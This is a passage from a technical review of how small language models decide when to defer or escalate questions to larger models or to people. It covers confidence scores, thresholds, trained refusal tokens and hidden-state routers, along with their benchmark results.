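*LoMASA*, a sales assistant built by Liu and Du (2026), lets us compare two confidence scores from the same model. At each step of a simulated negotiation, the assistant decides whether to commit to a quote and whether to involve a manager. Its main model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it takes little compute to run. Liu and Du took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, and in a separate run asked it to state its confidence as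 a number from 0 to 100.

For the decision to commit, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.016 with option probabilities and 0.125 with stated confidence. To assess how well each measure ranked cases, Liu and Du averaged the error rate as the model answered first only its most confident cases and then gradually more. This average was 9.2% with option probabilities and 15.2% with stated confidence. Some of this difference is not due to ranking, because the model also made less accurate decisions when it had to state a number (73.8%, compared with 79.5%).

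The researchers chose thresholds on separate validation cases, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the decisions the assistant would settle alone. In the test, the assistant settled 574 decisions alone and got 10.6% of them wrong. This suggests that a threshold set outside the model can produce roughly the error rate the operator wants when the test cases resemble the validation cases.

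Their cascade also shows that a good threshold doesn't help if the second model has nothing to add. Uncertain cases went first to a 27-billion-parameter model and then, if that model was also uncertain, to a salesperson. The second model made only 1.5% of the decisions to commit, and Liu and Du conclude that operators could skip this stage.

### Accurate models whose confidence is no guide

A more accurate small model doesn't necessarily have a more useful confidence score. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) studied fast decision models, which choose from a list of options in a single step and give each option a probability. The models picked the next command in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. He counted a choice as right if it matched the choice of a rule-based program. He sent the 30% of decisions with the lowest confidence to Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model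 that reasons before answering and was right 69% of the time by itself.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Gain over deferring 30% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | −1 point |
| Strands Decider 2B | 59% | 0.60 | −2 points |

Kev and Strands were the most accurate of the nine models that had no training on the game, but deferring their least confident decisions worked no better than deferring at random. The base version of Laya was less accurate on its own, but it reached 75% with deferral, the highest of the four. An operator who chose the small model by its accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one for this cascade.

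Laya's confidence was useful because it varied with the type of situation. It was high in fights and at doors, where the model was usually right, and low when the right choice was to leave or to collect an item, where the model was usually wrong. Among decisions with the same kind of right answer, its AUROC was 0.52, so it barely distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. The same confidence score might be worthless in a game where all the situations were about equally hard.

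Part of the advantage also came from the order of the options. The game always lists them in the same order, and the right answer was first in 41% of questions. When Bailo shuffled the options, Laya's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72 and its gain fell from 15 points to 7, while Strands still gained nothing. Across nine models and both orderings, a higher AUROC tended to come with a larger gain over random deferral (rank correlation 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match).

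### How much comes from the rate and how much from the ranking

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared several scores at the same escalation rate. On 8,398 multiple-choice questions, their small model, Qwen3-0.6B, got 49.5% right, and their large model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 67.5%. One score was the entropy of the option probabilities. Two others each measured the probability that a second run of the small model gave to the original answer. For the precision score, they rounded the model's weights to fewer bits before the second run. For the option-order score, they moved each option one place along the list.

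| How the questions were chosen | Accuracy, 20% escalated | Accuracy, 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.0% | 58.4% |
| Entropy | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Precision | 54.7% | 61.5% |
| Option order | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Perfect choice | 69.5% | 76.5% |

Changing the order of the options exposes some confident guesses. On a question about John Stuart Mill's view of justice, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.894. Reordering the options lowered the probability of that same answer to 0.090.

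When 20% of questions were escalated, choosing them by entropy was less than one point better than choosing at random, although entropy's AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.68. The likely reason is that small and large models often fail on the same questions, as Zellinger and colleagues observed. The small model got about 34% right on the third of questions it was least confident about. The gain from escalating 30% by entropy implies that the larger model got roughly 56% of such questions right, well below its overall 67.5%.

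The option-order score loses its lead once its extra model runs are counted. Khan and T measure each run by how much model data the computer has to read. Rerunning the small model takes one unit per question, and running the large model takes 3.2. Option-order scoring with 20% of questions escalated therefore takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 1.64 units per question beyond the first answer. With the same 1.64 units, an operator using the entropy score, which needs no rerun, could escalate 51% of questions and reach 61.3% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for option-order scoring.

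Setting the escalation rate outside the model can help even when the confidence score is weak, because most of the gain came from escalating more questions rather than choosing them better. Using entropy to choose half of the questions for escalation raised accuracy by 11.4 points over the small model alone. Choosing half at random would have raised it by 8.9 points, so more than three-quarters of the gain came from the rate. An outside threshold achieves that part of the gain with almost any score, as long as most of the values aren't tied. The ranking added the remaining 2.5 points, while a perfect ranking would have added 18.1. Moving the threshold or recalibrating the score can't recover the difference.

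## Can a small model be trained to say when it should defer?

Unlike moving a threshold or recalibrating a score, training the small model can change how it ranks questions for deferral. Several groups have trained models to give the deferral decision in their own output, as a special token, a refusal or a choice to delegate. All of them use the model's own right and wrong answers as the training signal.

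### A confidence token after each answer

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-REF, a method that adds a "confident" and an "unconfident" token to the small model's vocabulary. The model first answers every training question. The researchers then attach the confident token to each right answer and the unconfident token to each wrong one, and fine-tune the model on these labeled answers. They exclude the text of the wrong answers from the training signal, so the model learns to flag such answers without learning to produce them.

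After training, the model ends each answer with one of the two tokens, and their probabilities give a routing score:

score = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident)).

If the confident token has a probability of 0.6 and the unconfident token 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Self-REF trains the model to produce this score, but the operator sets the threshold below which questions go to the large model. In one test question, Llama 3 8B wrongly answered that female catheters are longer than male ones and added the unconfident token. The question went to Llama 3 70B, which answered correctly. On a question about processor design, the small model attached the confident token to a wrong answer, so the error was not corrected.

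Chuang and colleagues measured how many questions Llama 3 8B had to escalate to a large model for the two together to match the large model's accuracy alone. The questions came from MMLU (academic subjects), OpenbookQA (school science), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MedQA (medical exams).

| Score used for routing | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence, untrained | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
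| Token probability, untrained | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Token probability, fine-tuned model | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

On MMLU and MedQA, routing with either untrained score could match the large model only by escalating every question. The fine-tuned model is a fairer baseline for Self-REF, because fine-tuning may also have made the small model better at these subjects, and the large model had no such training. Compared with that baseline, Self-REF's escalation rate is 51 percentage points lower on MMLU but only five points lower on GSM8K. With Mistral 7B as the small model, Self-REF had to escalate between 50% and 75% of questions. The baselines all use a score and a threshold, so the experiment doesn't compare Self-REF with prompted self-abstention.

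### Learning to refuse

*SATER* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to refuse questions when their confidence fell below a level set in the prompt. Each model attempted every training question ten times, which gave an estimate of its accuracy on that question. The question then appeared in the training data ten times, with the required confidence set to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The model learned to give a correct answer if its accuracy exceeded the required level, and otherwise to reply "Sorry, I can't answer that." A model that gets a question right six times in ten therefore learns to answer it at 0.5 and refuse it at 0.7.

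The large model was DeepSeek-V3. Shen and colleagues scored the routing on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect), assuming that the large model is always right. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 0.45 across six benchmarks. AutoMix, in which an untrained model repeatedly checks its own answer, scored 0.03. Margin sampling, which uses the gap between the model's two most likely options, scored 0.08. A separately trained scorer modelled on FrugalGPT scored 0.29.

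Refusing also saves time. In another version of the system, the small model answers each question ten times and the system takes a vote among the answers. With the original Qwen2.5-7B, escalated questions were delayed by an average of 422 tokens before escalation. Training the model to write shorter answers cut this delay to 270 tokens, and adding refusal training cut it to 13.

*DiSRouter* uses a chain of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model either answers or replies "I don't know", which passes the question to the next larger model. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own record of successes, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and √(1 − α) for a refusal, where α is the weight the operator gives to cost. As in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, the model does best by answering only if its chance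 of being right exceeds the reward for refusing. That threshold is 89% when accuracy comes first (α = 0.2), 71% when accuracy and cost are balanced, and 45% when cost comes first (α = 0.8). The prompt states which setting applies.

In the balanced setting, the chain got 77% of questions right at an average cost of 0.32, compared with 85% at a cost of 0.90 for the largest model. GraphRouter, an external router trained for the same setting, also got 77% but at a cost of 0.46. AutoMix got 58% at a cost of 0.58.

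Before training, the same Qwen2.5 models rejected questions largely at random when prompted, so the selectivity probably comes from the training. But the main results don't include a chain of prompted, untrained models as a baseline, and neither do those of Shen and colleagues. The nearest substitute in both studies is AutoMix, in which the model checks an answer rather than deciding whether to give one.

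### Rewarding the choice to delegate

Yang and colleagues tested the same models on the same choice, Self-Solve or Delegate, before and after training. They trained the models using reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the choice matched the model's measured ability and −1 when it didn't.

The models deferred so rarely that this training nearly failed. The method samples 16 responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all 16 choose Self-Solve, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Qwen3-4B produced both choices on only 183 of 2,260 maths questions (8%) and 111 of 3,266 science questions (3%). Its training therefore began with just those questions and moved on to the full set once the model had started to vary its choices. OLMo2-7B produced both choices on 81% of the maths questions, so it didn't need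 this first stage.

The scores below are macro-F1, on which a model with Qwen3-4B's ability gets about 0.45 in maths by always choosing Self-Solve.

| Model | Maths, untrained | Maths, trained | Science, untrained | Science, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
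| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The trained models solved problems as well as before. But when the researchers instead fine-tuned the models to output only the label, the models kept on average just 34% of their accuracy on maths and 20% on science, so they lost most of the ability they were supposed to judge.

Yang and colleagues then paired the two smallest models with Qwen3-235B on the maths test:

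| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Untrained, prompted to choose | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Random routing at the trained model's rate | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trained to choose | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Large model alone | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The trained Qwen3-4B delegated 73 of the 490 questions, or 15%. Delegating 73 at random would have added about three points to its accuracy, while its own choices added 11. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right questions to delegate, whereas in Khan and T's experiment with entropy, most of it came from escalating more questions.

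The test makes that choice fairly easy, though. It mixes 300 grade-school problems with 100 competition problems and 90 from the AIME, a much harder US competition, so a model can do well by recognising where a problem comes from. To check this, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, which lowered macro-F1 by 3 to 10 points across the six models. So at least 19 of the 29 points that Qwen3-4B gained in training would remain if it could recognise only the source.

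The maths labels are also too lenient for a system that returns a single answer. A problem counts as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. At p = 0.3 that is 83%, so the model usually learns to keep a problem that it gets wrong 70% of the time. The label is more likely than not to be Self-Solve once p passes 13%. But if an error is four times as bad as an escalation and the large model is right 86% of the time, the escalation rule is to keep a problem only when p is above 0.86 − 0.25 = 61%. The lenient labels may be why Qwen3-4B delegated only 15% of the problems after training, although it gets 31% wrong. On science, where three of the five attempts had to be right, Self-Solve becomes the more likely label at p = 50%.

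### Making errors costly

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with a penalty for wrong answers instead of labels for each question. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

p − λ(1 − p).

This beats the zero for abstaining when p(1 + λ) > λ, so the model should answer only if

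p > λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 91% for λ = 10. This rule is equivalent to the one for escalating to an infallible human. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 and an error loses 1 + λ, so L = 1, W = 1 + λ and the threshold is 1 − L/W = λ/(1 + λ).

The full reward also deducts 0.5λ for a badly formatted response. In the main experiment, a response longer than 4,096 tokens counted as badly formatted, so a long attempt at a hard puzzle was somewhat less worthwhile than the formula implies.

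Mohamadi and colleagues first tried stating the penalty in the prompt, telling 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed this.

Training with the penalty had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about an island where each person either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ = 0, the model answered almost everything and got 84% right. With λ = 10, more than 99% of its answers were right, but it abstained on about a third of the puzzles, including over 95% of the hard ones, so the share of all puzzles it got right fell to about 66%. With λ = 20, it stopped answering altogether.

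They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions:

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The mild penalty (λ = 1) reduced correct answers by one percentage point and wrong answers by five, so most of the abstentions were on problems the model would otherwise have got wrong. Raising λ to 10 increased abstentions by 28 points, and about 25 of those were on problems that the λ = 1 model got right. An operator might accept that if an error is 11 times as bad as an escalation, but most of those escalations would be wasted if errors are less harmful.

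None of these models passed its questions to a larger one, but retrying the small model was enough to resolve some abstentions. When the researchers gave the λ = 1 model the same puzzle again after each abstention, up to 64 times, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts raised it from 87.6% to 90.3%, with an average of 1.43 attempts per problem. An operator could therefore try the small model once or twice more before calling the large one.

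### How much training adds to simpler scores

An untrained model that defers badly when prompted may still have useful token probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' maths tests, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80. With the untrained model, agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78, the probability of the least likely token in a single answer 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75. Methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57.

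By this measure, applying a threshold to the token probabilities of one ordinary answer achieves most of what training does. However, the small model has to finish that answer, which the operator may then discard, whereas the trained model decides after about 150 tokens of reasoning. Deciding early saves little if the small model keeps 85% of the questions, so the case for training is then weak, but it saves much more if the model hands over most of them.

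Self-REF's narrow lead on GSM8K also suggests that training a model to defer improves little on ordinary token probabilities for some maths tasks. But Shen and colleagues found margin sampling almost useless on GSM8K, at 0.02 against 0.46 for their trained model. Margin sampling summarises token probabilities differently from the baseline used for Self-REF, and the choice of summary may matter as much as the training.

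Training can also correct how often a model delegates without making it better at choosing which questions to delegate. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on explanations written by a stronger model, and it then chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems itself, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had never delegated. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

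It is less clear whether the decision itself has to be trained. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, on MATH with a model trained to state an accurate confidence, applying the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to that confidence outside the model. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation did better when there was one. Yang and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's representation of the question, leaving the model unchanged. It scored 0.71 on maths, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same set of runs. The probe used only the question, so one that reads the answer as the model writes it could do better.

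### New subjects and new large models

Trained deferral carries over to new subjects, but the loss varies a great deal between models. Chuang and colleagues trained Self-REF on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU. Mistral 7B had to escalate 75% of questions to match the large model, compared with 70% after training on MMLU itself. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 39% to 70%. Chuang and colleagues call the degradation slight, which is fair for Mistral but not for Llama, because the share of questions Llama could keep fell by half. Even so, 70% is lower than any baseline achieved on MMLU.

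The three models that Shen and colleagues trained had an average routing score of 0.53 on the four benchmarks used in training and 0.32 on the other two. One of those two, ARC-Easy, consists of easier questions from the same collection as a training benchmark, so 0.32 may overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar questions. On its own unseen benchmarks, *DiSRouter* still clearly outperformed external routers in the balanced setting, but only barely in the setting that prioritized cost.

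Yang and colleagues found that training transferred better from science to maths than from maths to science. After training on science, Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 on maths, almost as high as after training on maths. After training on maths, it scored only 0.51 on science, compared with 0.64 when trained on science and 0.42 untrained.

Another test used 722 Python programming problems, and the untrained models delegated none of them. After training on maths or science, Qwen3-4B delegated between 8% and 11% of them, although about 32% of its single attempts failed. The training carried over to programming, but the model still delegated too rarely.

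The model's choices about when to defer followed its own success rate on each problem more closely than that of OLMoE, an unrelated model. This suggests that it had learned something about its own ability, and not only which problems are hard for models in general. The Qwen3.5-9B that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned could barely match its choices to its own ability.

Switching to a different large model should be easier than switching subjects, because these training signals all depend only on whether the small model was right. The only direct test is in *DiSRouter*, which removed two of its five models without retraining the rest. In the balanced setting, the system's score for accuracy minus weighted cost fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. Chuang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues each used one large model throughout.

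The same independence means that the small model never learns which questions the large model would also get wrong. The operator also has to adjust the threshold when the large model changes. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, replacing a large model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time raises the threshold from 55% to 70%. In both Self-REF and *SATER*, the operator changes one number, which in *SATER* is in the prompt.

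With Reinforced Hesitation, the operator has to retrain the small model to change the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a single model on MATH with the penalty stated in the prompt. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 increased that model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

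## How does a learned router read the need to escalate from hidden states?

An operator can adjust a learned router by moving its threshold, without the retraining that Reinforced Hesitation needs. Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained one such router, the Capability Head, without changing the small model.

### From an answer to a score

In the standard setup, the small model first writes its whole answer. For each token it generates, its final layer produces a hidden state, which is a vector of d numbers, so an answer of N tokens produces an N × d matrix. The Capability Head takes this matrix as input and does not use the prompt's hidden states, so the same design works for both text and image questions.

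Answers vary in length, so the system compresses the grid to a fixed size. A small neural network, the encoder, then reduces it to a summary z, and the score is

p_cap = σ(h(z)),

where h turns the summary into a single number and σ converts that number to the range from 0 to 1. A high score means that the small model can probably handle the question. If the score is below 0.8, the question goes to the large model. A score of 0.62 for the Seattle station would therefore trigger escalation, however confidently the small model had worded its answer.

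Ghasemabadi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for every pair of models and every benchmark in their main results. Under the escalation rule, the threshold on the small model's chance of being right is q − L/W, which can't be higher than q, the large model's chance of being right. Qwen3.5-27B is right 65% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro, so 0.8 would be too high for an average question even if L, the penalty for escalating, were zero. But the scores aren't true probabilities, so the 0.8 is a setting to adjust rather than an 80% chance of being right. On the same benchmark, the Capability Head for another small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had an average gap of 0.31 between score and accuracy.

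### Training on the small model's own record

The training data consists of 120,000 examples from 15 sources, including photographs, charts, scanned documents, app screens, maths problems, trivia and tool use. The small model answers each one, and the researchers save its hidden states. A judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, then compares the answer with the reference and gives it a score y between 0 and 1, so a partly correct answer can earn partial credit. Training adjusts the Capability Head to minimise the weighted squared error over the M examples:

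loss = (1/M) Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

If the Capability Head gives 0.9 to an answer that the judge scored 0, the squared error is 0.81. Predicting 0.6 instead would reduce it to 0.36. The weights wᵢ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers in the training data.

The weights may also explain some of the poor calibration. Suppose the small model gets 80% of the training examples right, and the weights give right and wrong answers equal total influence. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the score that minimises the loss is then 0.5. The scores still rank answers in the same order, but they no longer match how often the answers are right.

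For a 9-billion-parameter model, generating the data and training took less than a day on one high-end GPU. That includes the time spent on a second component, which chooses between answering, asking for more information, using a tool and abstaining.

How well a Capability Head predicts the small model's failures depends heavily on the variety of its training examples. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a head trained on the full mixture reached an AUROC of 0.84 on ScreenSpot-Pro, while one trained only on visual maths problems reached 0.62. Training on visual maths alone therefore didn't enable the head to predict reliably when the model would click on the wrong button.

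### Which layer, and how much of the answer

The choice of layer mattered much less. For Qwen3-VL-4B in thinking mode, the AUROC averaged over the benchmarks was 0.85 for layer 5, 0.87 for a middle layer and 0.86 for the final layer. The researchers chose the final layer because it was better on their other measures. Its average gap between score and accuracy was 0.14, compared with 0.16 for the middle layer.

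Waiting for the complete answer wastes time if the small model is already going wrong. Ghasemabadi and colleagues therefore trained versions that read only the beginning of the answer:

| Answer tokens read | AUROC | Average gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The first 200 tokens of an answer contain most of the usable signal, but only for a Capability Head trained on answers cut off at that point. With Qwen3-VL-2B as the small model, the routed system's average score was 0.65 when the Capability Head read whole answers. When the same head read only the first 200 tokens, the score fell to 0.59 and spending on the large model fell by a third, so much of the loss probably came from under-escalation. A head trained on 200-token beginnings restored the score to 0.65 at about the original cost.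 Deciding early lets the small model stop writing, but the published costs exclude the small model, so they don't reflect this saving.

The researchers also tested whether the small model's token probabilities could do the same job. For Qwen3.5-9B on ScreenSpot-Pro, they averaged the probabilities of the last 100 tokens of each response. These averages overlapped heavily for right and wrong answers, while the Capability Head separated the two much better. The researchers show only the two distributions, without an AUROC for either. They also tried only one way of summarising the probabilities, and an average over 100 tokens can hide low probabilities on the few tokens that give the screen position. Yang and colleagues got much better results on maths by using the least likely token. The comparison is therefore evidence against using this average, but it doesn't rule out other ways of using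 token probabilities.

### What the routed systems saved

Across the seven pairs of models, routing cut spending on the large model by 27% to 53% and kept most of the large model's accuracy. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, or five for Gemma, which has no ScreenSpot-Pro result. "Thinking" marks small models that reasoned at length, as all the large models did.

| Small model → large model | Small alone | Routed | Large alone | Saving |
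|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B → 27B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B → 32B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-4B → 27B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking → 32B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Gemma-4B, thinking → 31B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Gemma-4B → 31B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, thinking → 32B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 27% |

The savings are smallest for the weakest small models, because they get more questions wrong and the system has to escalate more often. An operator who pays to run the small model would also save less than the table shows.

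The Capability Head learns to predict only whether the small model will succeed, so it can't detect when the large model would add little. On the visual maths benchmark MathVerse, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 and the large model scored 0.89. The system still spent $1.24 on escalation, about a quarter of the cost of using the large model throughout. This raised the score to 0.91, but an operator might have preferred to accept 0.88 and avoid the expense.

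Escalation can help even when the large model is worse overall. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.54 and the 32B model scored 0.52, but the routed system scored 0.57. A random mixture of the two would score between 0.52 and 0.54, so the Capability Head apparently picked out items that the large model did better on.

The biggest savings came on AndroidWorld, in which a model completes tasks on a phone over many steps. The Capability Head makes a new decision at each step, so the large model can take over for one difficult action instead of the whole task. Qwen3-VL-4B completed 47% of tasks alone, and the 32B model completed 58%. The routed system completed 60% and cut spending on the large model by 90.7%, from $2.70 to $0.25. It called the large model 300 times and the small model 3,667 times. Without a reported margin of error, the two-point lead over the large model could be chance,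 but the saving is far too large for that. With Qwen3.5-9B and a 27B model, routing raised success from 51% to 56%, short of the large model's 59%, and saved 86%.

### Other routers, other moments, other labels

The Capability Head normally runs after the small model has answered and is trained to predict how good the answer is. Other designs change the timing, the training target, or both. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, built ProbeDirichlet, which makes the routing decision before the small model starts writing. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local or Escalate?*, applied a probe to a speech model at the moment it starts to speak. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, trained their router to predict whether escalation would correct an error. *Disagreement-Guided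 Weak-to-Strong Routing* uses a training label that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Shaikh's Bayesian self-escalation can stop the small model mid-answer, but it uses token-level signals instead of hidden states.

| Router | What it reads | When it decides | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Head | Final-layer states of the answer | After the answer, or after a fixed number of tokens | How good the small model's answer is |
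| ProbeDirichlet | States of the question at every layer | Before the answer | Whether the small model's answer will be good enough |
| Speech probe | States at layer 22 | As the reply begins | Whether the small model's answer will be wrong |
| Bi-directional cascade | Option probabilities at several layers, plus the question | After the answer | Whether the small model is wrong and the large model right |
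| Disagreement probes | States of the question and the answer | After the answer | Whether the large model would answer differently |
| Bayesian self-escalation | Token probabilities and entropy | At any token | Whether the small model will be right |

### Deciding before the answer

ProbeDirichlet averages the hidden states over the question's tokens to get one vector per layer. It combines these vectors in a weighted sum, which a linear classifier turns into a score. During training, it draws the layer weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1. This randomness stops the classifier from depending on a few layers. After training, it fixes the weights at their average values.

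Wu and colleagues trained the router on 12,000 questions to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should defer to GPT-5. Its AUROC was 0.69 on benchmarks used in training and 0.65 on others. Asking the small model to evaluate itself scored 0.50 on both, and semantic entropy scored 0.57 and 0.55. The random layer weights contributed little, since a plain average over all layers reached 0.68 on the training benchmarks. Using only the final layer reduced the AUROC to 0.54.

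That seems to contradict Ghasemabadi and colleagues, whose final-layer version worked well. But their Capability Head reads the hidden states of the finished answer, whereas ProbeDirichlet reads those of the question. The models and classifiers also differ, and the best layer is not the same for every system.

The training mixture again had a large effect on the AUROC:

| Trained on | Alpaca (general requests) | Big-Math | MMLU (academic subjects) | MATH (never trained on) |
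|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Alpaca and Big-Math | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

After training on general requests and maths, the probe still performed at about chance on academic subjects. It did well on MATH only after training on other maths problems. The training data includes questions closely related to each of the "unfamiliar" benchmarks, so the score of 0.65 is little evidence of how ProbeDirichlet would handle a new kind of question.

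Wu and colleagues also created RouterXBench, a framework for comparing routers. It uses AUROC to measure how well a router predicts the small model's failures, independently of how strong the large model is. Other measures cover particular uses, such as a tight budget or a high accuracy target. The measure for a high accuracy target is the share of questions the small model can keep while the system recovers between 85% and 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models.

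With random escalation, accuracy rises in a straight line with the escalation rate, so the small model would answer 10% of the questions on average. With ProbeDirichlet, it answered 18.5% on the benchmarks used in training and 15.4% on the others, so GPT-5 still answered more than four-fifths of the questions. A router with an AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, but it avoids few calls to the large model when the operator wants nearly all of that model's accuracy.

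### Deciding as the reply begins

A speech assistant can't easily take back an answer that it has started to speak. He and colleagues worked with MiniCPM-o 4.5, a 9-billion-parameter model that can listen and talk at the same time. When it switches from listening to speaking, the router takes hidden states from layer 22 and forms a feature vector φ from the latest state and two averages. The estimated risk of a wrong answer is

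risk = σ(w · φ + b),

where w and b are the only numbers that training changes. The labels came from GPT-5.4 mini, which judged the model's answers to about 5,200 calibration questions. If the risk is above the threshold, the assistant says "Hmm, let me double-check that—one moment" and waits for GPT-5.5, which can search the web.

The researchers set thresholds that would escalate 15%, 30% or 50% of the calibration questions. At the 50% setting, the system escalated half of 240 test questions and raised accuracy from 42.1% to 69.2%, about eight points higher than random escalation at the same rate. Sending every question to GPT-5.5 raised accuracy to 79.6% but increased the average wait from 6.0 to 8.7 seconds. On other test sets, the same threshold escalated between 21% and 63% of questions, so spending on GPT-5.5 can vary even when the threshold is fixed.

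The probe detects some kinds of error better than others. Its AUROC was 0.81 for answers that were specific but wrong, which made up 70% of failures. For slips in multi-step reasoning it was 0.47, no better than guessing, probably because the model hasn't yet made the slip when it starts to talk. Reading the states two chunks of speech later raised the average AUROC on the external test sets from 0.755 to 0.791, but by then the assistant has begun its answer.

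He and colleagues also show how much the best layer can depend on the input. For typed maths questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.93 at layer 22 but 0.37, worse than chance, at the final layer. For spoken questions, a probe trained on speech scored 0.94 at the final layer. Qwen3-8B, the text model from which the speech model was built, doesn't have this weakness at its final layer, so the later training must have introduced it. An operator who changes the small model, or even the form of its input, should test the layers again.

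### What the probe should learn to predict

Most of these routers learn to predict whether the small model will fail, although the optimal rule depends on q − p, the gain from escalating. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a question asks which biome has cold winters and is known for its pine forests. Both models chose taiga, but the answer key says deciduous forests. The key is almost certainly wrong, since taiga is the biome of northern conifers. A probe that perfectly predicted this "failure" would escalate the question and gain nothing, because the large model's answer is also marked wrong.

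Warren and Dras trained their router on a more direct label, which is positive only if the small model is wrong and the large model is right. The router tracks how the small model's preference among the answer options changes from layer to layer, and uses a tiny auxiliary model to estimate the large model's confidence from the question alone. With Llama 2 13B and 70B, the method reduced the number of questions sent to the large model by up to 42.5%. The drawback is that researchers need the correct answers to the training questions and must run the large model on them, then repeat the run if they change the large model.

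*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* removes the need for correct answers. Suppose the large model answers the same question many times, and s(y) is the share of those answers that are y. If nobody knows the truth, the large model's answers can stand in for it. The chance that the small model's answer a is right is then s(a), and the chance that a new answer from the large model is right is Σ s(y)². The gain from escalating becomes

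q − p ≈ Σ s(y)² − s(a) = [1 − s(a)] − [1 − Σ s(y)²].

The term 1 − s(a) is the chance that the large model's answer differs from the small model's. The term 1 − Σ s(y)² is the chance that two of the large model's answers differ from each other. Subtracting it lowers the priority of questions that the large model answers inconsistently.

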